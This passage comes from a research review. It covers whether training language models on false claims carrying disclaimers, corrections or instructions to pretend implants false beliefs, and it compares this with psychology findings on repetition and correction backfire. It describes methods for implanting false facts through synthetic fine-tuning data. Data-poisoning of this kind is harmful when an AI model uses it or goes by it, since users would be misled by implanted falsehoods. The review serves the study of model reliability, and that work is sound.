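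The null result may also have occurred because 40,000 documents were too many for a warning to show any effect. In a separate experiment with unlabeled documents, belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, belief in the plausible facts was already high on the open and multiple-choice questions, while belief in the egregious facts kept rising up to 40,000. If a disclaimer made each document count for a quarter as much, 40,000 labeled documents would have the same effect as 10,000 unlabeled ones. Scores on those two tests would then hardly change for plausible facts but would fall for egregious ones, which is close to what the researchers found.

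The side-by-side test counts somewhat against this explanation, because scores there still had room to rise after 10,000 documents. Training on different numbers of labeled documents would show whether it is correct, but Slocum and colleagues used only the full set. If warnings weaken each exposure by three quarters, rather than doing nothing, they could be very useful to a developer whose training set mentions each myth only a few times.

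### An instruction to pretend

One training setup did prevent models from adopting the false claims. Slocum and colleagues again trained on chats in which the assistant gives false answers, but they began each chat with a system prompt, text that sets up a conversation before the user's first message. The prompt laid out the false story, called it false, and told the model that "you must pretend as if these facts are true" when talking to the user. When they removed the system prompt and asked their questions normally, the models showed no belief in the false facts, whether plausible or egregious.

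Models that practiced asserting the false claims to users picked them up less than models that read documents marking them as false. This seems odd, since asserting a claim sounds worse than reading that it is false. The result is encouraging for van der Linden and Kyrychenko's similar method, but Slocum and colleagues tested only whether the model picked up the false claims, not whether it became more truthful.

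The instruction had a weaker effect in documents than in chats. Each document began with a summary of the false story and an instruction to pretend that it was true. This notice eliminated belief in the egregious facts and substantially lowered scores on the side-by-side test, but it did not completely prevent belief in the plausible facts.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes training change a part of the model that handles role-play instead of the part that answers truthfully. In their view, a warning alone gives the model no role to play, so training changes its ordinary answers. They also suggest that models may be less critical of documents than of chats.

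The evidence for this explanation is the pattern of results, since the researchers didn't look inside the models that had learned to pretend. They examined a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, after training it on unlabeled documents about 20 false and 20 true facts. A classifier that read the model's internal activity could tell most of the false facts from true ones, but not the most plausible false ones. It relied partly on a feature that responds to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have stored some implanted claims a little like hypotheticals. That makes it more believable that models store pretended claims separately, but this model wasn't told to pretend.

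Another possible explanation is that the model may have copied its false answers from the story in the system prompt during training instead of memorizing them. It could no longer do this once the prompt was removed. Similarly, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B barely memorized their four-digit codes when it could copy them from the input.

Copying can't easily explain all the results, though. The longest of the plain warnings also summarized the false story, and it failed to protect plausible facts. Among the documents, the instruction to pretend worked better than this warning, even though both came with a summary. This favors the role-play explanation. But none of these comparisons explains why chats did so much better than documents. The false story may have been easier to copy in a chat, or masking may have differed. The paper doesn't say whether the training masked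 the warnings, which could matter because removing the mask from the ordinary tag weakened belief on some tests. A useful further control would be chats whose system prompt gives the false story and calls it false, without asking the model to pretend.

A later experiment also shows that it matters where a model finds a claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept whatever facts appear in its prompt, using synthetic documents that each followed a masked block containing the document's false fact. The trained model accepted facts in its prompt more readily than the original, but it gave them up under sustained argument more easily than models with ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning. This fits the copying explanation, because a model that draws on its prompt has less need to store a claim. However, the new method used only 200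 to 500 documents per fact, compared with 10,000 for the ordinary one, which could also explain the weaker belief.

Role-play complicates the other results too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model with an implanted belief might be playing a role, or might hold the belief only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence against role-play. They told the original Llama, with no added training, to pretend that a false story was true. It kept up the pretense well on the open and multiple-choice questions but poorly once they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. It also gave up many of the false answers when they would have caused real harm, while models trained on the documents kept the plausible ones. The distinction matters for predicting when a model will give a wrong answer, since a model playing a role might stop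 when the context changes.

### Pressure, distraction and translation

Slocum and colleagues ran many tests of whether the false beliefs from the unlabeled documents would persist. In one, they told models that someone had just fine-tuned them on something false and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief only slightly. The Kansas model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When the original Llama had only received the false story in its system prompt, the same instruction led it to reject the story and give the correct facts.

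In another test, a second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argued against the claim over four turns of conversation. Except on some egregious facts, the trained models usually kept defending the claim, and they sometimes tried to convince Claude. Other tests added up to ten distracting clauses around the question, or translated it into Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Neither change reduced belief, although the synthetic documents were all in English. A different model, Qwen3-32B, still held to its false facts after reasoning for about 1,200 tokens.

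A simulated web search that returned a full and accurate account worked better, substantially reducing the models' belief in the false story. But a search result that supported the false story shifted the original Llama's belief just as easily, so the reduction shows that models follow what they have just read, not that they had retained the truth.

The egregious facts were less stable. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. A test that only asked the model to find errors would have suggested that the training had done no harm. Similarly, Kanaan and colleagues found that models rated a notice as doubtful but acted on it anyway.

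For the models trained with disclaimers or instructions to pretend, the charts show only the open question, the multiple-choice question and the side-by-side test, not debates, translations or distractions. So we don't know whether a warning that seems useless on a plain question would help when someone asks the model to reconsider. Disclaimers lowered belief in egregious facts on these tests, but a reworded question or a pushy user might bring that belief back. This is the danger with labeled falsehoods, whereas the tests of the unlabeled models check whether pressure removes a false belief.

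Such tests matter most for the pretending models, because their results look so good. Their training tied the false answers to a particular kind of system prompt, and similar cues might bring the answers back, as they did with the bad behavior in *Conditional misalignment*. Researchers could test this by giving the models a system prompt that resembles the original, such as an instruction to act in a play, and then asking about Kansas.

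### From long documents to short corrections

The labeled documents differ in several ways from the pairs in Raza and colleagues' vaccine. The simplest warning is 16 words long and is followed by about 500 tokens of argument for the claim. Training on such a text mostly teaches the model to explain why Kansas voted as it supposedly did. It teaches the model only a little about writing that the document is false, or nothing if the warning is masked. In the Lake Baikal example, by contrast, the rejection is longer than the claim, and there is no argument for the claim.

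The amounts differ even more. Raza and colleagues used 1,611 claims for the entire vaccine, while Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each fact. Even without a label, belief typically emerged only with at least 2,000 documents. A developer could reasonably conclude that a single mention of a myth, with a correction beside it, is very unlikely to make a model believe it. But even without that belief, the model could repeat the myth slightly more often. Slocum and colleagues were looking for strong, stable beliefs, and their tests could easily miss an exposure effect of two or three percentage points, which would still mean many wrong answers from a widely used chatbot.

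When the researchers replaced their varied documents with paraphrases of a single description, the models answered direct questions about the false fact almost as they had with the originals. Variety mainly affected whether the models applied the fact to related problems, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget from the wrong oven temperature. Labeled falsehoods that repeat a myth in the same few phrasings could therefore still affect how a model answers direct questions about it, if the myth is repeated enough times.

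The warnings also came at the start of the documents or messages, before the claim, so these experiments provide little evidence about corrections that follow a claim. They also provide little evidence about chats in which a user states a myth and the assistant rejects it, because the assistant in the researchers' chats always supported the myth. In chats without warnings, masking the user's messages during training weakened the model's belief in the claim compared with training on both sides, even though the assistant's replies still asserted it. The results apply most directly to long false texts under a short notice, such as an archive of propaganda with a warning on each page. A developer training on such material shouldn't count on the notice to stop the model from learning the claims.

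## Corrected social media posts about the Australian bushfires

A developer who wants a model to reject a myth is more likely to train it on short corrections than on 500-token documents with a warning at the top. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a small model on short Facebook posts containing a real-world myth, and compared it with models trained on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. Training on only 100 misleading passages of about 45 tokens each had a clear effect. Whether the corrected posts repeat the myth determines what they can show about labeled falsehoods.

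### The claim and the police figures

In January 2020, during severe bushfires in the Australian state of New South Wales, Facebook posts said that police there had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The number came from a police statement, reprinted in The Beagle's *Police take legal action against more than 180 people* (2020). Since early November, police had taken legal action against 183 people for bushfire-related offences, which included cautions as well as criminal charges. They had charged only 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. Another 53 had allegedly ignored a total fire ban, and 47 had allegedly dropped a lit cigarette or match.

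AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021) describes how the figure spread through a News Corp headline, "Arson arrest toll soars", and a tweet by Donald Trump Jr. It also reports that one of the 183 was a man who had allegedly cooked food in scrubland during a fire ban. The story supported a wider claim that arson had caused most of the fires. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019-2020 bushfires* (2022) found this claim circulating on Twitter. An official inquiry later attributed only 11 of the state's fires to arsonists trying to start a bushfire.

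The posts therefore contain two errors. They replace 24 with 183, and they turn charges over alleged offences into arrests of arsonists.

### Do the corrected posts repeat the myth?

The posts came from a Facebook dataset that *Before It's Too Late* (Tian, Booth and colleagues, 2025) had used to predict how misinformation spreads. Tian and Rizoiu took two groups of posts that endorsed the arrest claim and left out one post that rebutted it. They wrote a corrected version of each text they used.

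According to the appendix, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, though the main text gives its name as Qwen3.5. Each training set had 256,000 tokens, with the misleading posts, corrected posts or neutral text in the same 100 positions. The misleading posts made up 1.76% of their set. All three sets also contained true passages about other bushfire offences, including the total of 183 people, so a model could be trained on that number without being trained on the myth. The researchers trained three models on each set, each with a different random seed (the starting point for a run's random choices).

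The paper doesn't print a corrected post, so it's unclear whether the corrections mention the arrest claim. The appendix explains only that the number and the legal wording changed together. That sounds as if the corrections replaced 183 arsonists arrested with 24 people charged, and the models' answers also suggest this. One model trained on the corrected posts wrote that "14 people were charged over alleged deliberately lit bushfires". The number is wrong, but the sentence reads like a plain police report and doesn't mention a false story about arrests.

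If the corrections replace the false claims with true ones, they aren't labeled falsehoods, and these models learned only from true statements. The experiment then tests an alternative to labeled falsehoods that Raza and colleagues' vaccine study didn't include. If the corrections repeat the claim in order to reject it, the comparison with neutral text measures the effect of exposure to the claim.

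### Three assertions against one

Tian and Rizoiu gave each model 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. No prompt supplied the false claim, and ten didn't mention arson. Two people labeled the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They counted only answers that asserted there had been arson arrests, not those that merely mentioned or denied them, and they agreed on every answer. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, explained below.

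| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers with a wrong number of people charged | Wrong threshold decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 48 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 68 of 96 |

Training on the misleading posts clearly taught models the story. The three models trained this way asserted it in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers, while no model in the other two groups did so more than once. Another model, trained on only 25 misleading passages, asserted it in 6 of 12. Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents per fact to change a model's answers, but they used a far larger model and tested for stable beliefs. A small model may need very little training text to learn a plausible claim about a narrow topic.

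The three models trained on the corrected posts made one assertion each, a rate of 8.3%. The models trained on the neutral text made a single assertion between them, a rate of 2.8%. The difference is therefore two answers, each from a different model.

Chance could easily produce this three-to-one split. If the corrected posts had no effect and the four assertions fell at random among the 72 answers, they would split at least this unevenly about 61% of the time. A standard 95% interval for small samples puts the true difference between −7 and +19 percentage points. Even this is too narrow, because it treats the 36 answers in each group as independent, although each model wrote 12 of them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and this test has only 72. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of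 this size would require about 270 independent answers per group.

So the result doesn't establish an exposure effect, but it doesn't rule one out either.

Models trained on the corrected posts rarely repeated the myth, but half of their answers gave a wrong number of people charged. This was about as many as after the misleading posts, compared with 2 of 36 after neutral text. The models trained on neutral text mostly didn't discuss charges. Those trained on the corrected posts had learned to bring up the charges without reliably learning how many people were charged, and they often gave 14.

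### Decisions based on the number

The last column covers decisions that depend on the model's number. Tian and Rizoiu asked each model 16 questions about how many people were charged over deliberately lit fires. A fixed rule then checked whether each number was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure of 24 is below both, so a reply of 133 or 183 leads to two wrong decisions. Each group of three models gave 48 replies, which led to 96 decisions.

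Here the models trained on corrected posts made 48 wrong decisions, compared with 68 for those trained on neutral text. This is some evidence that the corrected posts helped, although the two decisions from each reply are linked and each group had only three models. At the end of training, no model in any group answered 24. The correct decisions relied on wrong numbers that happened to be small enough, so they aren't evidence that the models learned the fact.

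The neutral models' errors also have little to do with the myth. These models often answered 133, although they had never seen the misleading posts. They had seen that police took action against 183 people in total, and may have confused that figure with the number charged over deliberate fires. A tester who looked only at the 86 errors from models that had seen the misleading posts would blame the posts for all of them.

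### Losing the number and keeping the story

Of the 15 assertions that followed the misleading posts, only seven gave the number 183. Others said 13 or 133 people had been arrested for arson. To find out which part of the posts the models had learned the story from, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately. They trained three models on each combination and asked each model four new questions.

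| Number in training | Wording in training | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving exactly 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arson arrests | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arson arrests | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Models learned the story from the arrest wording, regardless of which number came with it. They also stopped accurately describing people as charged over alleged deliberate fires. None of their 24 answers did so, compared with at least half of the answers from models trained on the charges wording. The effect also appeared on the original 12 prompts, where the two sets with the arrest wording led to 14 and 16 assertions of the story in 36 answers, and the other sets led to none.

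The passages in the first row are true statements that don't mention arrests. On the original prompts, they led to no arrest assertions in 36 answers, while the corrected Facebook posts had led to three. This difference could be chance, and the new passages also differed from the posts in other ways, so it is at most a hint that the corrected posts kept some trace of the myth.

The models trained on the misleading posts also answered 183 less often as training continued, from 22 of 48 replies about a quarter of the way through to three by the end. Fifteen of those 22 replies had changed to 133. Wrong decisions still rose from 78 to 86, because 133 is also above both thresholds.

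Tian and Rizoiu compare this with fuzzy-trace theory, a theory that people remember the gist of what they read for longer than the exact details. A simpler explanation is based on word prediction. "Arrested for arson" is a familiar phrase that a model can produce without having memorized a particular post. An exact number is harder to predict because many others would fit the sentence equally well, and the rest of the sentence doesn't indicate which is right. The experiments don't test either explanation.

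The second row of the table matters most to developers writing corrections. A model may learn the false story from a note that corrects the figure from 183 to 24 but still refers to "arson arrests". Graders can make a similar mistake if they check only the number, since a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers here. People can also keep reasoning from a story after someone has corrected it. However, *Black Summer arson* (2025) tested a misleading article about these same fires on human readers and found corrections largely effective.

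### True statements after false ones

In the bushfire experiment, each model was trained on either the misleading posts or the corrected ones. Tian and Rizoiu also tested the effect of training a model on a falsehood first and the truth later. They trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then on true statements about the same countries. The correction consisted only of the true answer, with no note that the earlier statements were false.

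Two tests measured the outcome. The factual test compared the probabilities that a model gave to the true and the false capital. This shows which answer the model favors, but not whether it would assert that answer. The other test was a game, *Guess the Capital*, in which a simple program tries to identify a country's capital among eight city cards. The program asks the model seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. A single wrong answer can't change which card it picks. The models had never trained on the game.

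In the first version, the false statements replaced the true ones entirely. The researchers swapped capitals among 11 countries, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the altered data, and then trained it for 2,048 more updates on data that included the true statements. They gave the same further training to clean models, which had learned the right capitals from the start. They ran the experiment three times, each with a different set of countries.

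The corrected models appeared to recover fully on the factual test, where they preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100% of comparisons. But in the game they picked the true capital only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight cards. The clean models scored 88.4% after the same correction.

Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the fact but not the decisions that depend on it. That is a little misleading, because most of the decisions were right before the correction. After the false training, the models still scored between 81.1% and 93.5% in the game. Their scores collapsed during the training on true statements. They mostly lost the ability to answer the game's questions, replying "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct. They had not fallen back on the myth, since they picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards.

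The damage seems to come from the combination of false training and correction, since clean models stayed competent after training on the same true statements. The researchers also gave some of the models an equal amount of further training without the 11 countries, to separate the effect of the correction from that of more training. After allowing for both comparisons, the correction lowered the scores of the models previously trained on falsehoods by 67, 27 and 72 percentage points in the three runs. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) found something similar in GPT-2 models, which lost unrelated knowledge when they trained on facts that contradicted what they had recently learned.

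Still, this result comes from one small model and one kind of fact. Tian and Rizoiu planned to test nine combinations of model and subject, but in six, the clean models weren't good enough at the game to begin with. In two of the other three, some clean models also did badly after the further training, so the losses couldn't be attributed to the falsehoods.

### When the true statements stayed in

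Most of the loss disappeared in a second version, which added the false statements to the true ones instead of replacing them. For each country, the model saw 465 true statements and 1,000 false ones before the correction. Afterwards, both the misled and the clean models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons. The misled models' score in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, and in some comparisons they did better than the clean ones. Several of the clean models also got worse at the game, so this version can't precisely measure the harm from the falsehoods. It also used different countries and some different technical settings, so keeping the true statements may not be the only reason for the milder result.

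This version is closer to training on labeled falsehoods because the data contains both the claim and the truth, though it doesn't label which is which. The ratio of true to false statements made a large difference. In related runs with 465 true and 500 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases. With 1,000 false statements, they always did. A correction that states the myth and the truth once each has roughly the first ratio. Its label should help, but stating the truth as often as the myth doesn't guarantee that a model will prefer the truth.

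The corrected models also differed from the clean ones in a way the factual test did not detect. When the researchers explicitly told the models to use the false capital in the game, the corrected models picked it on 125 of 165 boards and the clean models on 72. The corrected models also preferred the true capital by a much smaller margin. Picking the false capital when told to isn't an error, so these picks don't count as assertions. But the false answer was easier to elicit from a model that had once learned it, even after the correction had restored its ordinary answers.

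Leaving the false statements out of later training did not remove them. After 2,048 updates on other geography, the number of answers that started with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements worked much better. In single runs with two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, the corrected models wrote true sentences about all 12 capitals. The false statements did not return in 48 factual tests after another 512,000 tokens of training that didn't mention those countries.

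### False capitals that a direct question misses

Exposure to false statements can raise the chance of a false answer before any such answer appears, as it did in some of the models that received no correction. In one experiment, with 999 false statements spread over all the target countries, no answer to 55 questions named a false capital. But in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probability that an answer would begin with the false city was 13.5%, compared with 0.005% after clean training. If the software draws words at random, some users would see the false answer.

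The form of the question also mattered. Tian and Rizoiu asked models that had learned false capitals about the currency or continent of a country's capital. When asked only for the currency of Chile's capital, one model answered "Chilean peso", but when it had to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Over 231 such questions, the false capital affected 63 answers when the model had to name the city first and only one when it didn't.

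Neither way of asking consistently produced more false answers. After false training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct asserted the false capital for 6 of 12 countries when asked for a city and for 11 when asked for a sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the false capital for 11 countries when asked for a city but the true capital for all 12 when asked for a sentence. In 10 of Llama's 17 false assertions, the model gave the true capital the higher probability when the researchers compared the two capitals directly.

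## What happens when people read a myth and its correction

Psychologists studied whether corrections spread myths long before anyone fine-tuned a language model on labeled falsehoods. They have also compared people who read only a correction with people who never encountered the claim, a comparison that most of the model studies lack. Two early studies suggested that warning people about a false claim can make them more inclined to believe it, and researchers went on to advise teachers, journalists and science communicators against repeating myths. Later experiments with better controls have mostly failed to find the effect.

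### Repetition makes a claim seem true

The concern comes from the *illusory truth effect*, which is people's tendency to judge a statement true more often if they have seen it before. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements that few of them would know to be true or false. Later they rate the truth of a mix of old and new statements, and they tend to rate the old ones as truer.

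Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96% of studies on the subject reported statistically significant results, which suggests that some unsuccessful experiments were never published. After adjusting for this bias, Ye and colleagues estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If people's ratings on a ten-point scale typically lie two points from the average, that is a rise of about 0.7 points. The effect is small, but Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, cite earlier findings that it can last a month and that it occurs even when a statement contradicts what people know.

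The usual explanation is *fluency*, or how easily people process a statement. A familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Other things that make reading easier have the same effect. *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which people were more likely to accept statements like "Osorno is a city in Chile" when they were printed in a dark, readable color than in a pale one. In another, people judged "woes unite foes" to be truer than "woes unite enemies", apparently because it rhymes. Participants also estimated that more people held an opinion when they had read it several times, even though it came from the same person each time.

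Ye and colleagues found 40 estimates of what happens when the first reading comes with a sign that the statement is false. On average, participants rated these statements 0.18 standard deviations *lower* than new ones. Because participants had not read the new statements in the experiment, this difference is close to an exposure effect, and its direction is reassuring.

But the result varied a lot with the kind of sign. Telling people after the whole list which statements were false lowered their ratings by 1.12 standard deviations, while a plain "false" label, the kind of sign most like a disclaimer, made no clear difference. The estimate for the label was 0.04, based on only five results, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.38, so the label might have reversed the effect or left all of it in place.

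### Older adults and repeated warnings

Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues tested how well people remember such labels over time in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005). Thirty-two adults aged 18 to 25 and 32 aged 71 to 86 read health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel" on a screen. Each claim appeared for five seconds, followed by the word "true" or "false" for a second and a half. Participants saw half the claims and their labels once and the other half three times. Either 30 minutes or three days later, they saw the claims again, mixed with new ones, and marked each as true, false or new.

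| Group and delay | False claims marked "true" after one warning | After three warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, 30 minutes | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults, three days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults, three days | 24% | 14% |

Repeated warnings helped the younger adults at both delays. They helped the older adults after half an hour but had the opposite effect after three days. The older adults didn't become similarly confused about true claims. After three days, they marked as false 16% of the true claims they had seen once and 19% of those they had seen three times.

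In a second experiment, some participants saw a claim twice with question marks in place of the label, and learned that it was false only on the third showing. Twenty minutes later, the older adults marked 35% of these claims as true, compared with 24% of the claims they had seen only once, with the label. This situation is common outside the laboratory, because fact-checkers usually address myths that people have already heard.

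These numbers don't show that the warnings were worse than saying nothing. The researchers didn't measure how many people would have believed the claims without reading them in the experiment, and participants could mark an unfamiliar claim as "new" instead of judging it. The 40% also comes from only about 16 people. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) point out in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* that all the claims were true, because Skurnik's team didn't want to show people false medical advice. Every "false" label was therefore wrong, and some participants may have distrusted the labels.

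### The flu vaccine flyer

The most influential study used a flyer from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The flyer listed facts and myths about the flu vaccine, such as the myth that its side effects are worse than the flu. Schwarz and colleagues report that readers mistook 4% of the myths for facts right after reading the flyer and 15% half an hour later, when they rejected only 2% of the facts. By then they also had less favorable attitudes toward vaccination and weaker intentions to get vaccinated than people who had read no flyer. A version that gave only the facts improved attitudes and intentions at both times.

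Psychologists call it a *familiarity backfire* when a correction, by repeating a myth, makes people believe it more than they would have with no correction. The flyer study became the standard example. In *Misinformation and Its Correction*, Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012) advised communicators to avoid repeating the myth and to reinforce the facts. Lewandowsky later illustrated this advice in a blog post, suggesting that communicators say vaccinations save many lives rather than call it a myth that vaccines cause autism.

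The evidence was weaker than the advice suggested. The study was never published, and the surviving description omits how many of the myths people believed if they had read no flyer. Without that figure, we can't tell whether 15% is high or low. Only the results on attitudes and intentions include a comparison with people who read no flyer. Swire and colleagues suggest another explanation for those results, that people who distrust vaccines may defend their view when a flyer challenges it, however familiar the myths are.

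A later study by Cameron and colleagues (2013) included the same flyer and tested people's knowledge before they read it and again a week later. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) reports that every version of the material reduced misconceptions, and that the version with myths and facts worked best and the one with only facts worked worst.

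### How a reader could keep the claim and lose the label

The proposed mechanism depends on two kinds of memory. *Recollection* brings back details, such as where someone read a claim and whether it was marked false. *Familiarity* is the quick sense of having seen the claim before, without the details. Recollection takes effort and fades within days, while familiarity lasts longer. Swire and colleagues give the example of a person who reads that playing Mozart to a child will not raise its IQ. Many psychologists assume that the person stores the original claim with a "negation tag". If the person later can't recollect the tag, the link between Mozart and intelligence still feels familiar, so it seems true.

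Recollection and familiarity both lead people to accept a true statement that a fact-checker has confirmed. When a claim is false, recollecting the correction leads people to reject it, but familiarity still leads them to accept it. The theory therefore predicts that corrections will wear off faster than confirmations, and that anything that weakens recollection, including delay, old age and distraction, will make this worse.

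According to a rival theory from the 1990s, the error happens during reading, because people automatically accept every statement as they understand it and sometimes fail to complete a second, effortful step of tagging it as false. Skurnik and colleagues argue that their results count against this. Under this theory, seeing a warning three times gives a person three chances to attach the tag, so it should never do harm. The older adults evidently did attach it, since the extra warnings helped after half an hour, so they must have lost it afterwards.

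### Belief that drifts back

Swire and colleagues tested these predictions with 20 common myths and 20 facts. Participants rated their belief in each statement from 0 to 10, read an explanation of whether it was true, and rated it again immediately, half an hour later or a week later. The first experiment had 93 students. The second had 109 people over 50 and added a three-week delay.

The corrections worked well at first, but some belief in the myths returned within a week. Belief in the facts stayed at the level it reached after the explanations for at least that week. The familiarity theory predicts this asymmetry. But average belief in the myths never returned to its starting level, even in the older group after three weeks. In the student experiment, belief in only one myth was higher at the end of the week than at the start, rising from 5.04 to 5.33 after a brief correction.

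Detailed corrections remained more effective over time than brief ones, although at the longest delays this advantage did not extend to people aged 65 and over. The brief corrections repeated the myth twice and said only that it was false, while the detailed ones repeated it once and added three or four sentences on why it was wrong or where it came from.

Repeating a myth when correcting it may even help. In experiments by Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky (2017), corrections that repeated the misinformation reduced people's reliance on it more than corrections that avoided it. The researchers suggest that a reader with both versions in mind notices the conflict and revises the old belief. NPR's *Can Repeating False Information Help People Remember True Information?* cautions that the retraction that works best a few minutes after reading may not work best weeks or months later.

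Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, reviewed the research on backfire effects, including claims that corrections backfire when they challenge people's political views. They count a result as a backfire only if belief in the myth ends up higher than before the correction or higher than in a group that saw no correction. Skurnik's experiment with older adults doesn't meet this standard. The effects that did meet it came mostly from weak measurements. Backfires appeared in 37% of the measures that relied on a single question and in 8% of those that combined several.

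The difference makes sense because answers to a single question are noisy. A person who gives an unusually low rating before a correction will probably give a higher one next time, regardless of the correction. If researchers look separately at people with low initial ratings, this movement back toward the average can be mistaken for a backfire.

### When the correction is the first a person hears of it

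Most of these studies used myths that people already knew, so they did not test the case most relevant to labeled falsehoods, in which the correction itself introduces the claim. Ecker and colleagues designed three experiments, with a total of 1,718 participants, to produce a familiarity backfire if one could occur.

They chose six false and six true claims that almost nobody had heard. One true claim was that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Some participants saw only fact-checks, styled as social media posts, which stated each claim and marked it "TRUE" with a green tick or "FALSE" with a red cross. The fact-checks gave no reasons, because reasons would have made them easier to remember. A week later, participants answered questions that tested the claims indirectly. For example, they rated how much they agreed that Facebook is spending money to promote inoffensive language on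 its platform. A control group had seen neither the claims nor the fact-checks, and asking about a claim directly would have exposed that group to it.

The table gives average agreement with the false claims on these indirect questions, from 0 to 10.

| Experiment | Never saw the claims | Saw only the fact-checks, a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06 (108 people) | 5.40 (92 people) |
| 2 | 5.01 (128 people) | 4.99 (144 people) |
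| 3, easy memory task while reading | 5.11 (150 people) | 4.74 (128 people) |
| 3, hard memory task while reading | 5.11 (the same 150) | 5.08 (130 people) |

The first experiment seemed to show a backfire. The difference of 0.34 points was statistically significant (p = 0.022), although the two groups later gave almost identical ratings when asked about the claims directly. When the researchers repeated the experiment with more people, the difference disappeared. In the third experiment, the fact-checks made people slightly less inclined to reason from the false claims.

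Across the three experiments, the average score was 5.06 for people who never saw the claims and 5.01 for those who saw only the fact-checks, or 5.12 if the second figure is taken from the group with the hard memory task. Ecker and colleagues calculate that the pooled data are about nine times more likely if the fact-checks had no effect than if they had one. Judging by their standard errors, a backfire of more than about 0.2 points looks unlikely. That rules out a large effect on the average reader, but a few readers could still have come to believe the claims. If one reader in a hundred went from complete disbelief to complete belief, the average would rise by only 0.1.

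One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers ran the control group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Its members had to take part only once, while between 16% and 32% of participants in the other groups didn't return for the delayed test. If those who returned were more careful readers than the control group, the fact-checks would seem somewhat more effective than they were.

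In the second experiment, the effect of a brief correction wore off within a week. People who answered the questions about a minute after reading the fact-checks scored 3.65, compared with 5.01 in the control group, but people tested after a week scored 4.99. Confirmations of true claims lasted better, still raising agreement from 4.77 to 5.48 after a week. This fits the idea that familiarity works against a correction, though here it only canceled the benefit rather than causing harm.

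The third experiment used a memory task to test the effect of distraction. Participants saw a pattern of dots before each fact-check and had to recognize it after reading. Remembering seven scattered dots eliminated the correction's benefit on the indirect questions, while remembering four dots in a row did not. The distracted readers still did no worse than people who had never heard the claims. But they were distracted while reading, not while answering, so the experiment provides little evidence about how someone who has learned a correction properly would respond to a confusing question.

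Two papers from 2023 found much the same. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) repeated an experiment in which correcting vaccine myths had reportedly backfired, but found no such effect. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) covers three experiments in which people read a correction about the cause of an event without having read the original error. The corrections did not backfire in the first two, even after a week.

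The third used scenarios that made readers suspicious of the correction, such as a denial from a city spokesperson who might have something to hide. People's ratings again showed no backfire, but the answers they wrote in their own words did. The likely cause is distrust of the correction rather than familiarity with the myth. The result is still relevant because written answers are the closest human equivalent to a model's assertions.

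### The warehouse fire

A correction can fail without backfiring. *Continued influence* is the effect that a false claim still has on people's reasoning after they read a correction. Johnson and Seifert (1994) developed the standard experiment, which *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* (2024) describes. Participants read a news story that leads them to believe flammable material in a closet caused a warehouse fire. Some then learn that the closet was empty. Everyone then answers questions about what happened and why.

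A correction weakens the influence of a myth but doesn't remove it. Swire and colleagues report that, across such studies, people who read a simple retraction typically refer to the misinformation about half as often as people who read none. A reader might accept that the closet was empty and still mention the flammable material supposedly stored there when asked why the fire burned so fiercely.

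Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend that a correction supply an alternative account of the event, and the story shows why this should help. A reader who learns that the closet was empty no longer has a cause for the fire. If they have to explain it, they can choose between an incomplete explanation and a complete but false one. If the correction adds that investigators found signs of arson, the reader has a true explanation to replace the false one.

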